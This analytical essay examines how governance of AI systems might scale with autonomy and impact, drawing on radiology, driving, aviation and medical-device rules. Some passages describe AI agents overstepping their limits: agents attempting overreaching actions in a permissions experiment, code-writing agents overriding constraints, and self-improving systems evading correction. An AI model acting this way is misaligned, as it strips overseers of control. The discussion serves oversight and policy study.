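Approval may stop helping once the AI is good enough. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this based on correlation neglect, the mistake of treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same information.

Suppose a doctor is 80% sure that a faint shadow in an image is harmless, and her software also puts the probability at 80%. If the two estimates were independent, and a harmless shadow was as likely as a harmful one to begin with, she could be 94% sure. But if both rest on exactly the same features of the image, the software's estimate adds no information and she should still be 80% sure. A doctor who treats such estimates as independent becomes overconfident whenever the software agrees with her.

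If people make this mistake, there is some level of AI capability above which the AI alone does better than a person with AI help. That level depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is moderate, the AI has to be considerably better than the person before it should work alone, because its help is still useful to them. If the overlap is severe, the AI should work alone as soon as it is even slightly better than the person. Training people could raise this level, as could a display that separates what is new in the AI's information from what the person already knows.

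This is a theorem, not a measurement, though it is consistent with the trial in which GPT-4 alone outscored physicians using it. It also concerns average accuracy, so it does not cover what a person adds when the software is down or the images change unexpectedly.

Once the software works unattended, an individual radiologist has no say over the images it clears. Radiologists as a group may still have a lot of say, because someone must decide how certain the software has to be before it clears an image and when to withdraw the software. Accountability may also become fairer, because a hospital that openly lets software clear images has to answer for that decision, whereas a doctor who signs 600 drafts a day takes the blame for errors she had no time to find. The risk of misplaced trust moves from the doctor, who no longer sees the cleared images, to the programme's managers, who may check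 the statistics carelessly.

The table sets out the three tensions at each step for a radiologist, and how good the evidence is.

| | Professional autonomy | Skill | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | She decides every case, but wrong advice sways her (measured) | She practises the whole task (colonoscopy studies measured unaided performance and disagree about a decline) | She can compare the advice with her own reading (inferred to help) |
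| **Approval** | She can refuse but may rarely do so when she should (measured for people approving an AI agent's actions, inferred for radiologists) | She practises checking more than searching (inferred to weaken unaided reading) | She learns only of the errors she notices (inferred) |
| **Unattended operation** | She has no say over single cases, though her profession may set the limits (follows from the design) | She gets no practice on the images the software clears (later loss inferred, partly from accountants) | Trust depends on the programme's records instead of on single cases (inferred) |

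The measured steps are mostly near the top of the table, and the inferred ones are mostly near the bottom. The evidence for worrying about high levels of autonomy is therefore weaker, partly because few hospitals have used highly autonomous systems for long enough to study them.

### Skill when no person is the fallback

Even if the software clears images alone and stops safely when something goes wrong, people may still need the old skill, at least for outages, audits and training successors.

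*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses both an automated checker and skilled people to find errors, and decides how much to spend on keeping the people in practice. If the checker improves, extra human skill prevents fewer errors while the checker is working, so the organisation spends less on practice. The model assumes that the organisation foresees the resulting loss of skill.

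In the paper's numerical example, the organisation with the weakest checker detects 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first fails. The organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% while it works but only 21.5% when it first fails, because the organisation has stopped paying for routine practice. Retraining starts at once and narrows the gap to six points within ten periods. These figures come from a model, not from a real organisation. The result also depends on people and software being substitutes. Some tools instead make an expert's judgement more valuable, which would give a hospital using them a reason to keep its experts in practice.

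By these figures, the organisation with the best checker would still detect more errors in total unless the checker was down for about 19% of the time, even if its people never recovered their skill during an outage. As in the earlier example with systems A and B, the reserve of skill is worth keeping mainly if errors during an outage matter more than other errors, or if detection must never fall below some minimum level. Gan and Gan calculate that guaranteeing detection of at least half of all errors during any outage would raise costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker. It would not raise costs for the organisations with weaker checkers, because they keep enough skill anyway.

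An organisation needs a reserve of skill before an outage starts, even if it promises to retrain people once one does. If training takes four periods to have any effect and people lose 10% of their skill in each period, the organisation has to begin with 37% more skill than it needs, because skill declines three times before the training takes effect.

Another option is to accept more false alarms for a while. In the model, letting the false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%. In a breast-screening programme, the higher false-alarm rate would mean about 1,500 more unnecessary recalls per 10,000 women. Postponing routine appointments would usually be kinder, so the reserve matters most for work that cannot wait, such as reading urgent head scans.

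Gan and Gan cite simulator evidence that airline pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires. In another study, of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience. Reading a mammogram is almost entirely perception and judgement, so it may be one of the skills that fade faster, though nobody has shown this for radiologists. The second study also suggests that hospitals should not count on a doctor's long experience to make up for a lack of recent practice in reading normal images.

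Auditing the software takes skill even if the software never stops working. Suppose it misses one cancer in every 5,000 images it clears, and a radiologist rechecks 50,000 of them. Her sample should contain about ten missed cancers. If she is out of practice and finds only five, the hospital will estimate the software's miss rate at half its true value. The estimate would be even lower if she tended to overlook the same faint cancers as the software. Counting interval cancers avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's reading, but the results take a year or more.

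Someone also has to train the next radiologists and judge the difficult images that developers use to test the next version of the software. As Bainbridge feared for automated plants, today's radiologists can probably supervise the software with skills they learned by reading images themselves, but their successors will have seen mostly the images it flagged as doubtful. A programme could give trainees old normal images to practise on, but it would have to start while it still employs people who can tell them what they missed.

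## The argument for matching governance to levels

Keeping radiologists in practice, auditing the images that software clears and running trials all cost money, so a health service cannot demand every safeguard for every AI system. Matching governance to levels is one way to decide which systems need which safeguards. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. AI systems at different levels of autonomy carry different risks.
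2. An assessor can reliably tell which level a system is at.
3. The risks at each level call for different safeguards.
4. Safeguards cost money and time.
5. So the safeguards that rules require should vary with the level.

### Testing the premises

Systems at different levels carry different risks, but a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risk rises with autonomy. They considered how greater autonomy would affect each of 14 values, such as privacy, safety and truthfulness, using reasoning and examples rather than counts of harm at each level. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, describe a plausible exception. An agent that works without approval but has a tested way of stopping safely may do less harm than one that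 hands difficult cases to a person who has stopped paying attention.

An assessor can often read a system's intended level from its design. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the code that runs an agent for its possible impact and the oversight it allows. They do this without running the agent, so the method is safe and takes few resources. It can show whether the agent has to ask for approval, but not whether anyone reads the request. Assessors also need to agree on a scale, since drafting a mammogram report is level 4 on one scale and level 2 on another. Hsu and colleagues want two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same way. A regulator could test for this by having several assessors classify the same twenty systems before any company's legal duties depend on the results.

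The most secure claim in this argument is that different risks need different safeguards. Someone who approves each action needs time and information, and someone who takes over on request needs enough warning. A system that runs unattended needs a way to stop safely by itself, and training approvers would not help because no one approves its actions.

Safeguards also cost money. Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, point out that most clinical-trial contracts don't pay for the staff time needed to test a tool locally, train staff, check the tool's output and monitor it. They expect that work nobody funds or assigns will mostly not get done. A long list of duties could therefore protect patients less than a short one that a hospital can afford to follow.

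Even if all four premises are true, they support the slightly different conclusion that rules should require the safeguards that prevent the most harm for their cost. A system's level is only a partial guide to which safeguards those are. Suppose a validation study costs 50,000 and would reveal a fault that harms one patient in 10,000. The study would prevent one injury per decade in a clinic with 1,000 patients a year and ten injuries a year in a screening programme with 100,000 women a year, even though the software is at the same level in both.

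### Where a level can mislead

The consequences of a system's actions may matter more than its autonomy. Hsu and colleagues compare an unsupervised agent that only reads data with an assistant that drafts a bank transfer for someone to approve with one click. Judged by their actions alone, the unsupervised agent is less risky.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people in one group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that an agent asked them about, or 40%. Suppose 1% of the bank transfers an agent drafts are wrong, the person approving them lets 40% of those through, and each one costs 10,000. Errors then cost an average of 40 per transfer. If the unsupervised agent gets 5% of its tasks wrong and each error costs 10, the average is only 0.50 per task. Removing the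 approver would raise the average error cost per transfer from 40 to 100, so autonomy still matters here, but much less than what the agent is allowed to do.

The best reply is to base the rule on consequence as well as autonomy. Autonomy affects how many errors get through, and consequence determines how much harm each one does. Neither is easy to determine from a list of permitted actions. An agent that can only read data could still leak customers' records, so Hsu and colleagues also record how sensitive its data are.

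A developer can claim a lower level than its system has in practice. Hsu and colleagues would check such claims against evidence of how the system is used. In their scheme, an agent is at tier 2 if a person approves every material action, and at tier 3 if it handles the whole task and asks for help when unsure. A bank that wants its agent classed as tier 2 has to show that its staff take time over approvals and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show people approving by reflex, the agent counts as tier 3 regardless of its settings.

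This is a good answer, but a bank could tell its staff to wait ten seconds before each click, and a high approval rate may be reasonable if the agent is nearly always right. Hsu and colleagues also suggest planting errors, which is harder to game. They distinguish between a profile that a bank compiles from its own documents, one it backs with its own tests, and one an independent assessor has tested. It would make sense to require the independent test whenever a lower tier would save the bank a lot of money.

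A related worry is that adding an approver makes a risky system look safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. An agent's effective level could therefore vary with how tired or rushed its overseer is.

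Giving people more control over permissions does not necessarily help. One group in the experiment on overreach wrote their own permission rules in advance. In the initial random sample, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than asking people as the agent worked. The group had only 16 people, but even the low end of the confidence interval is a difference of about 10 points.

Some practices can make approval more than a formality. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends keeping checkpoints for consequential events, rotating approvers and testing them regularly on cases with known answers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers to predict what an action will affect and find how to undo it before they are shown the answer. A regulator could treat approvers like any other safeguard and relax other requirements only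 as far as tests show that the approvers catch errors.

Some duties should apply at every level. Wójcik and colleagues describe a coordinator at a trial site who pastes a patient's records into a public chatbot for a summary. The summary omits a reason for excluding the patient from the trial. Later, nobody can establish which model wrote the summary, what text the coordinator entered or whether the summary affected the decision. A tool that only summarises would be near the bottom of any scale of autonomy, yet they think unapproved use like this may currently be the most common failure.

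Providing a way to stop the system is another such duty. Even the most autonomous agents described by Feng and colleagues have an emergency off switch. Rules based on levels can include such duties by setting a minimum for everyone: a list of permitted tools, a record of which version produced which output, a named person in charge and a way to stop the system. But the same duty may be much harder to meet at a higher level. A doctor using an AI system for a second opinion can stop it by closing a window, but stopping an agent halfway through a batch of payments may leave some sent and others unsent, so its operator needs a tested way to reverse or finish them.

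### Autonomy and impact together

Wójcik and colleagues propose that the combination of autonomy and impact should determine how strictly to govern each use of the AI tools that hospitals use to run clinical trials, for example to find suitable patients. Autonomy runs from administrative support (level 1) through decision support (level 2) and semi-automated work (level 3) to acting without review (level 4). Impact runs from low, such as scheduling, through moderate and high to critical, such as deciding alone who joins a trial. A tool that drafts internal summaries has the same autonomy as one that drafts explanations for patients deciding whether to take part, but much less impact. Yang and colleagues similarly want the intensity of governance to depend on autonomy, clinical consequences and the setting.

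Wójcik and colleagues list requirements for each level of autonomy and, separately, for each level of impact, but not for each combination, so the framework is not a full grid. A hospital could apply the stricter of the two sets of requirements. The framework also partly counts autonomy twice, because it rates supporting a decision about who can join a trial as high impact, but making the same decision without review as critical. Wójcik and colleagues describe the framework as unvalidated, and they did not develop it with trial staff or regulators.

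By analogy, the four uses of the image reader would fall roughly here:

| | High impact | Critical impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Level 2: decision support** | Second opinion; draft report | |
| **Level 3: semi-automated** | Filter | |
| **Level 4: acts without review** | | Only reader of low-risk images |

The draft report could even be at level 1, where Wójcik and colleagues put AI that drafts consent documents. This wouldn't do much damage, because the second axis, impact, requires validation, a record of decisions and explicit oversight for a high-impact tool at any level. But impact does little to distinguish the four uses, because an error in any of them can mean a missed cancer. It would distinguish them more clearly from a tool that only schedules appointments.

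Neither axis measures integration. A programme that uses the filter but keeps all its radiologists is in the same cell of the grid as one that has cut its staff, though only the second would be in serious trouble if the software failed.

Each consideration bears mainly on different duties. Impact determines how much evidence a programme needs before it starts. Autonomy determines who has to catch an error, and so whom to train and what to monitor. Integration determines how much spare capacity the fallback needs. Applied to the image reader, they suggest duties like these:

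| Use of the AI | Validation | Training | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Test doctors with and without the AI, including on images it gets wrong | Which kinds of image the AI misreads | How often doctors change their reading, and whether they are right to | Switch it off and read as before |
| Filter | Compare the whole process with ordinary double reading | Reading without a colleague's second look | Cancers that surface after a single reading | Enough radiologists to restore double reading, or a plan to postpone screening |
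| Draft report | Test doctors and drafts together, with planted errors | Examining the image before reading the draft | Share of planted errors that doctors catch | Doctors who still write some reports themselves |
| Only reader of low-risk images | Run the AI alongside doctors who still read every image | A group that stays skilled at reading normal images | Rechecks of cleared images, and cancers that surface later | A rehearsed return to human reading, or a plan to postpone screening |

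The duties for the draft report are demanding despite its low level, because its safety depends almost entirely on the doctor. The duties for the second opinion are the lightest, provided the programme does not quietly start to rely on it.

Wójcik and colleagues call for a pilot that runs the AI alongside the existing process before a trial site depends on it. The site and the trial's sponsor must agree on acceptable error rates before testing starts, and set the conditions for withdrawing the tool at the same time as those for using it. A pilot for screening would have to be large. To be 95% confident that the AI misses fewer than one cancer per 5,000 images it clears, a programme would need about 15,000 cleared images with no misses, and more if it found any. A small programme might have to rely on evidence from elsewhere and check only that its own scanners and patients are similar.

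One of their conditions, that people review every high-impact output even after a successful pilot, does not carry over well to screening programmes. A site considering a few dozen patients for a trial can feasibly do this, but in screening it would rule out sole reading and could push doctors towards signing hundreds of reports they had no time to check.

### Certifying an agent's level

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would cap a software agent's level for a given set of tools and a given environment. Each certificate would accompany its agent so that other developers, and even other agents, could read it.

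To get a certificate, a developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case". The third party could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, a written argument that a system is safe in stated conditions. It sets out what the agent must do to qualify for a level, the evidence that it does so, and the conditions in which the evidence holds. For a level 3 research agent, a developer might submit logs of the agent asking its user which sources to trust. The third party would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or send the case back for revision. Renewal after a change would follow the same steps, though a minor update could go through faster.

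Feng and colleagues call their test, in which the agent gets more help each round until it passes, an "assisted evaluation". With a pass mark of 80%, it might go like this:

1. The agent does the tasks alone. If it passed, it would be at level 5, but it scores 60%.
2. A helper, who may be a person or another AI, approves or rejects what the agent proposes. It scores 70%, so it is not at level 4 either.
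3. The helper also gives advice and states preferences. The agent scores 85%, which puts it at level 3.

An agent that needs the most help takes five rounds, so a tester can save money by starting at the level she expects.

The certificate sets a ceiling, for example that the agent never acts above level 3, but this test measures how little help the agent needs to do well. The agent in the example does badly without advice, but the result doesn't show that it would stop and wait for advice. It might carry on and make more mistakes. A tester could check the ceiling directly by refusing to answer the agent's questions and seeing whether it goes ahead anyway. This would also catch an incompetent agent that never asks questions.

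How little help an agent needs in an evaluation is also weak evidence of how people use it. In a report on Claude Code quoted by the website Ftrain, Anthropic compared METR's evaluation, which credited a Claude model with handling tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with actual use, where 99.9% of turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the figures are not directly comparable, since one measures how long a task would take a person and the other how long the agent ran. Still, it concluded that users gave its models less freedom than the models could handle. The figures date from early 2026, and agents have improved a great deal since.

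An agent can also operate above its certified level. One certified at level 4 is in effect at level 5 if its approver never reads the requests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a controlled study by Chen and colleagues in which people were less willing to hand over more work because they had a limited understanding of the agent, even as it became more capable. How much people delegate therefore depends on them as well as on the agent, and an evaluation with a cooperative helper does not measure the people's part. A certificate could set the limit before release, but the issuing body would also need records of use, such as the approval logs that Hsu and colleagues want from banks.

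### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues think agents at the top level should be banned, not just put under stricter conditions. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". At lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders, for example. An agent that writes new code could create security holes that nobody foresaw, or override the limits people set for it. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit that would justify these risks, and prefer agents that leave people some control.

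One example used to support this argument is a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the mistake. The incident strongly supports requiring an independent check before an irreversible act, but it is weaker evidence against autonomy in general, because an agent that wrongly moves a meeting does little harm. The people in 1980 also had other instruments to consult, which someone approving an agent's request may not have.

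The scope of the ban depends on how it defines full autonomy. In their table of levels, Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if its model creates and runs new code. Under that definition, which doesn't mention constraints, the ban would cover coding agents that many programmers use every day, including ones confined to a closed test environment. If the ban covers only agents that can get past their limits, far fewer people would object, but it would be hard to tell which agents can. Neither definition covers software that clears mammograms on its own, since it writes no code.

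Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define a fully autonomous AI differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. They reject any time limit on their position because they think some of the reasons for it will never expire. They welcome the safety measures that AI companies have adopted but argue that these do not guarantee safety. That is true, but human oversight does not guarantee it either, so the two have to be compared by how often and how badly each fails.

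Mitchell and colleagues themselves find that more autonomy can make an agent more helpful and efficient. Feng and colleagues add that a user may make the result worse if the material is too complex for her to follow, and that a level 5 agent may be acceptable in a simulation that cannot affect the outside world. Some jobs also leave no time for approval, as in Hsu and colleagues' example of software that blocks a fraudulent card payment within milliseconds, under rules it cannot exceed. Mitchell and colleagues could accept most of these cases because the agents would still have firm limits, so the disagreement is mainly about whether those limits will hold.

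Another approach is to restrict what an agent may do on someone's behalf. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) that people should ordinarily be able to delegate to an agent whatever they are entitled to do online. The agent would have to identify its purpose and the person it acts for, and websites could restrict it only to prevent concrete harms. This suits shopping and paperwork better than a ban does. But a person is entitled to empty her own bank account, so an agent that stays within her rights could still ruin her. She would need a way to delegate less than her full authority, for instance by setting a spending limit.

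A narrower ban may be easier to defend. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by international scientists for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A mistake in self-improvement could be unusually hard to undo, because the improved system might be better at avoiding correction. The paper acknowledges that nobody has made clear what would count as meaningful approval. If researchers could approve changes they didn't understand, the rule would offer little protection.

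## How existing rules use levels

Regulators already use different criteria to decide when stricter duties apply. For driving, the main threshold is whether a person may stop watching the road. European aviation guidance sets several thresholds, based on how much authority the machine has to decide. Under US law on medical software, the test is whether a clinician can review the reasons for a recommendation. The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for.

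### Driving

The SAE levels are an industry standard with no legal force of their own, so each government decides which rules depend on them. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration uses them to set crash reporting requirements. Under its order as amended in June 2025, companies must report even fairly minor crashes involving systems at levels 3 to 5, but must report a crash at level 2 only if it is serious, for instance because someone died or an airbag inflated. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles start at level 3.

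The manufacturer effectively chooses the level, because the level depends on the role its design leaves to the driver. A company can therefore stay outside California's permit rules by telling the driver to keep watching the road, however capable the car is. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" can steer and brake through an entire journey, but it counts as level 2 because the driver must supervise it. This arrangement makes sense only if drivers keep watching, but experiments suggest that they look away from the road more when using level 2 features than when driving themselves.

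The UN rules that European countries, Japan and many others use to approve new cars deal with this problem more directly. At level 2, UN Regulation 171 makes the car supervise the driver. It must warn her if she looks away for about five seconds, and eventually stop offering assistance if she keeps doing so. At level 3, Regulation 157 lets her look away on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. If she ignores a request to take over, the car must normally give her at least ten seconds, or about 360 metres at 130 km/h, before it starts stopping itself.

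Neither regulation covers a car with nobody to take over. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two texts that do, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The first is a regulation under which countries recognise each other's approvals, and the second is a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported the vote as an approval, but the first text could not take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent it to member countries on 30 July as draft Regulation 185, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

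The new texts depend much less on levels. They apply to any system that performs the whole driving task while it is switched on, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains, which takes in SAE's levels 3, 4 and 5 together. Drafting notes collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describe one class of features that may hand control to a "fallback user", so the difference between level 3 and level 4 survives as a feature of the design. The manufacturer's main duty is to prove safety. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what the technical regulation would require:

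- a safety management system inside the company
- virtual, track and road tests
- a written case that the system can perform the entire driving task safely
- monitoring and reports after the car goes on sale

An assessor will find a safety case much harder to check than a level. But a good safety case for a car sold in a rainy country would have to show whether the car can cope with a flooded road, which a level 4 label does not show.

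Countries also disagree about who is responsible for the driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use levels. Its test is whether a car can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling or monitoring it. If so, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must still take over when prompted and remains responsible for things like insurance. The company that obtained the car's authorisation is responsible for the driving, and if the car has no such person in it, a licensed operator takes on further duties. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

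German law has more steps. Since 2017, a driver using an advanced system may turn away from the traffic, but she must take over when the car signals her to or when the need is obvious. A 2021 law allows driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can remotely switch the car off or approve a manoeuvre. The owner remains liable for damage and must also insure the supervisor. Responsibility for the driving therefore shifts away from the person in the car in both countries, but in Germany the owner still bears much of the financial risk.

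There is little evidence about whether these rules work. The British Act and the new UN texts are too recent to judge. The American crash reports go back to 2021, but they count crashes and not miles driven, so a company with more cars will tend to look worse. It is easier to use them to find a particular fault, such as cars repeatedly hitting parked emergency vehicles, than to determine whether level 3 is safer than level 2.

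### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed official scale. Its concept paper of March 2024 starts from the four stages of a task that Parasuraman and colleagues described. It then asks how much authority the user keeps, meaning her ability to decide without needing the machine's approval. In the version that EASA published, the classes are these:

| Level | What the AI does | User's authority | Example |
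|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather and analyse information | Full | Sorts incoming data or predicts what comes next |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Full | Suggests a radio frequency, which the user accepts or changes |
| 2A | Decides and acts under the user's direction | Full | Continues an automatic landing unless the pilot breaks it off |
| 2B | Takes some decisions itself, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that divides up the work with the pilot as they fly |
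| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person who can override it after an alert | Limited | A drone in a fleet watched by one operator |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | None given |

EASA (2026) now adds a level 0 for software that processes information with no direct link to a user or a decision.

The company applying for approval assigns the system's level and has to justify it. EASA says that a company in doubt should assume the higher level. A system that meets several levels takes the highest one that its full capability allows, and it keeps that level even if crews mostly use it for something simpler. But the company should not split the system into tiny functions, because some of them would look far too autonomous. For example, an image reader that automatically crops each mammogram does the cropping without supervision, but that is no reason to put the whole product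 at level 3B. EASA tells the company to look at the high-level task that the user is responsible for. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint by Johnson and colleagues that anything is fully autonomous if its task is small enough.

The scheme combines this class with an assurance level, which aviation engineers give each piece of software according to how bad a failure would be, from A (catastrophic) downwards. EASA said it would at first accept AI trained on labelled examples only at C or below, and AI trained on unlabelled data only at D. It could therefore refuse a level 1A display because a wrong reading might bring down an aircraft, but accept a level 2B assistant if its mistakes were minor. This is the official scheme closest to the combination of autonomy and impact that Wójcik and colleagues proposed for clinical trials.

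EASA's requirements cover users as well as software. Users need explanations with the right amount of detail at the right time. The applicant must identify the new skills the job requires and provide training, followed by mentoring at work. It must also assess the risk of deskilling and give users a way to keep their skills, such as practising in a controlled environment. At the end of the training, someone should test whether users are still proficient. All these requirements should be stricter at level 2B than at level 2A.

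The guidance on overreliance is harder to apply. EASA considers any system that could create overreliance unacceptable in aviation. It defines overreliance as the point where the user can no longer oversee the system, and asks for tests showing that users still can. This makes the guidance workable, whereas a literal reading would rule out nearly everything, since experiments have found automation bias even with simple aids.

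Reliance also matters for the software that airlines and manufacturers use internally. In its 2026 paper, EASA suggests that a tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool has to qualify at a standard that matches the risk. A program that highlights cracks in a wing might therefore need qualification at one company but not at another where engineers also inspect every wing themselves. The check needs to be independent because an engineer who sees the highlighted cracks first may search less carefully elsewhere.

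Most of this is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on "AI trustworthiness" in response to the AI Act, whose requirements apply to aviation through aviation law. The specifications cover levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would connect them to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA (2026) published draft guidance on level 3 in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. EASA has to settle accountability at level 3, among other issues. It thinks current arrangements can stay at levels 1 and 2, because the user remains accountable, but expects level 3 to need new ones.

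It is unclear whether the duty on deskilling will survive in binding form. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's slides for the region's aviation authorities, still lists it among the objectives that EASA was matching to articles of the AI Act. Aviation staff would probably like to keep it. In an EASA survey about eight imagined uses of AI, professionals worried about losing knowledge and abilities if AI took over their tasks. They rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of the uses.

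The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to the scale itself. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that people must remain the only decision-makers, and it warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. That position would exclude level 2B and everything above it. EASA has, in effect, responded by moving slowly. Its proposal bars safety-related systems from learning while in service, so any update must go through a documented change.

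The scheme has almost no track record. EASA said in its 2024 paper that experience with the guidance was limited. Nobody can yet compare pilots who went through the scheme's deskilling assessment with pilots who did not.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration first asks whether medical software is a device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that gives recommendations to a clinician can be exempt from regulation as a device if she can independently review the basis for them and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A program that suggests a drug dose and shows the guideline and kidney test behind it could qualify for the exemption, but an unexplained risk score probably could not. In guidance from 2022, the FDA reasoned that software for urgent decisions should count as a device because the clinician may not have time for this review. The agency revised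 the guidance in January 2026, mainly to ease the rules for software that offers a single recommendation.

This test has the same weakness as SAE's levels, because it concerns what the clinician could do rather than what she does. A doctor with 48 seconds per patient may never open the guideline. The test also relies heavily on explanations, which can make wrong advice more persuasive.

The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so all four uses of the image reader would count as devices in the United States. Devices fall into three classes by risk, and greater autonomy does not always put a device in a higher class. Software that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist is usually in class II. The first AI system that the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image is also in class II.

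That system, IDx-DR, received authorisation in April 2018. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the eyes of someone with diabetes, and the software checks for retinopathy and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. In a trial of 900 people, it had 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and Sánchez notes that it met the FDA targets fixed in advance. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have retinopathy. At those rates, the software would find 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer 84 people who do not have retinopathy, so about half the referrals would be false alarms.

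Those errors are tolerable partly because the FDA authorised the software for only one disease, one type of camera, and adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A false alarm leads to an eye examination, and a negative result comes with advice to return in a year. These limits provide much of the protection that a supervising doctor otherwise would. Shujaat proposes similar limits for dental AI, which might, for example, be allowed less autonomy with children because they move during imaging and their jaws and teeth are still developing.

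The trial measured accuracy, so it cannot show whether fewer people went blind. It also compared the software with a reference diagnosis rather than with the care patients would otherwise have received. Many people with diabetes skip their eye examinations, and without the software they might not be tested at all.

American billing codes separate levels of autonomy more clearly than the FDA's classes do. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes, has used three categories since 2022:

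- **Assistive** software detects something and leaves the analysis to the doctor.
- **Augmentative** software analyses or measures it, and the doctor interprets the result.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time.

The autonomous category has three steps. At the lowest, the software offers options and a doctor has to act on them. At the middle step, it starts managing the patient but alerts a doctor, who can override it. At the highest, it goes ahead unless a doctor objects. The important change between the lowest and highest steps is the same as the one between levels 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system stops needing a person's approval and instead proceeds unless the person objects.

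The association's panel assigns the category when it writes a code, so hospitals cannot choose the category themselves. Autonomous analysis of retinal images has had its own code since 2021, and a clinic can claim payment for it without a doctor interpreting the images. The association also says that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its errors and carry insurance, which would shift responsibility much as Britain's driving law does.

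Payment can also keep a human reader in place in name only. If software drafts a mammogram report and a radiologist signs it, the software is classed as augmentative, and the hospital bills for the interpretation as hers. The category stays the same even if she stops opening the images. To make sure it was paying for her interpretation, a payer would have to look at how she works.

### The EU's AI Act

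The AI Act covers all sectors and classifies AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, requires transparency about some others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest mostly alone. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and border control. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk, but the same agent sorting holiday photos is not, even though it may act with the same freedom. The image reader would almost certainly be high-risk in all four uses, because the regulated products include medical devices that need an outside body's approval.

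Companies mostly classify their own systems, and the Act includes an exemption that resembles a level. A system with a listed purpose can avoid the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, checks for deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. It loses this exemption if it profiles people. The exemption is based on the idea that such systems do not materially influence decisions. The experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about this idea, because their agent influenced analysts mainly through the preparatory work.

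Autonomy enters more openly in Article 14, on human oversight. Companies have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". As appropriate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
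- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

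Article 14 covers most of what Sterz and colleagues think effective oversight needs. But it has no specific provision on time, and the trial of physicians trained in AI suggests that being aware of automation bias may not protect people from it. A hospital could show that its radiologists have a stop button, a training certificate and the authority to reject any draft without showing that they would catch a cancer the draft missed.

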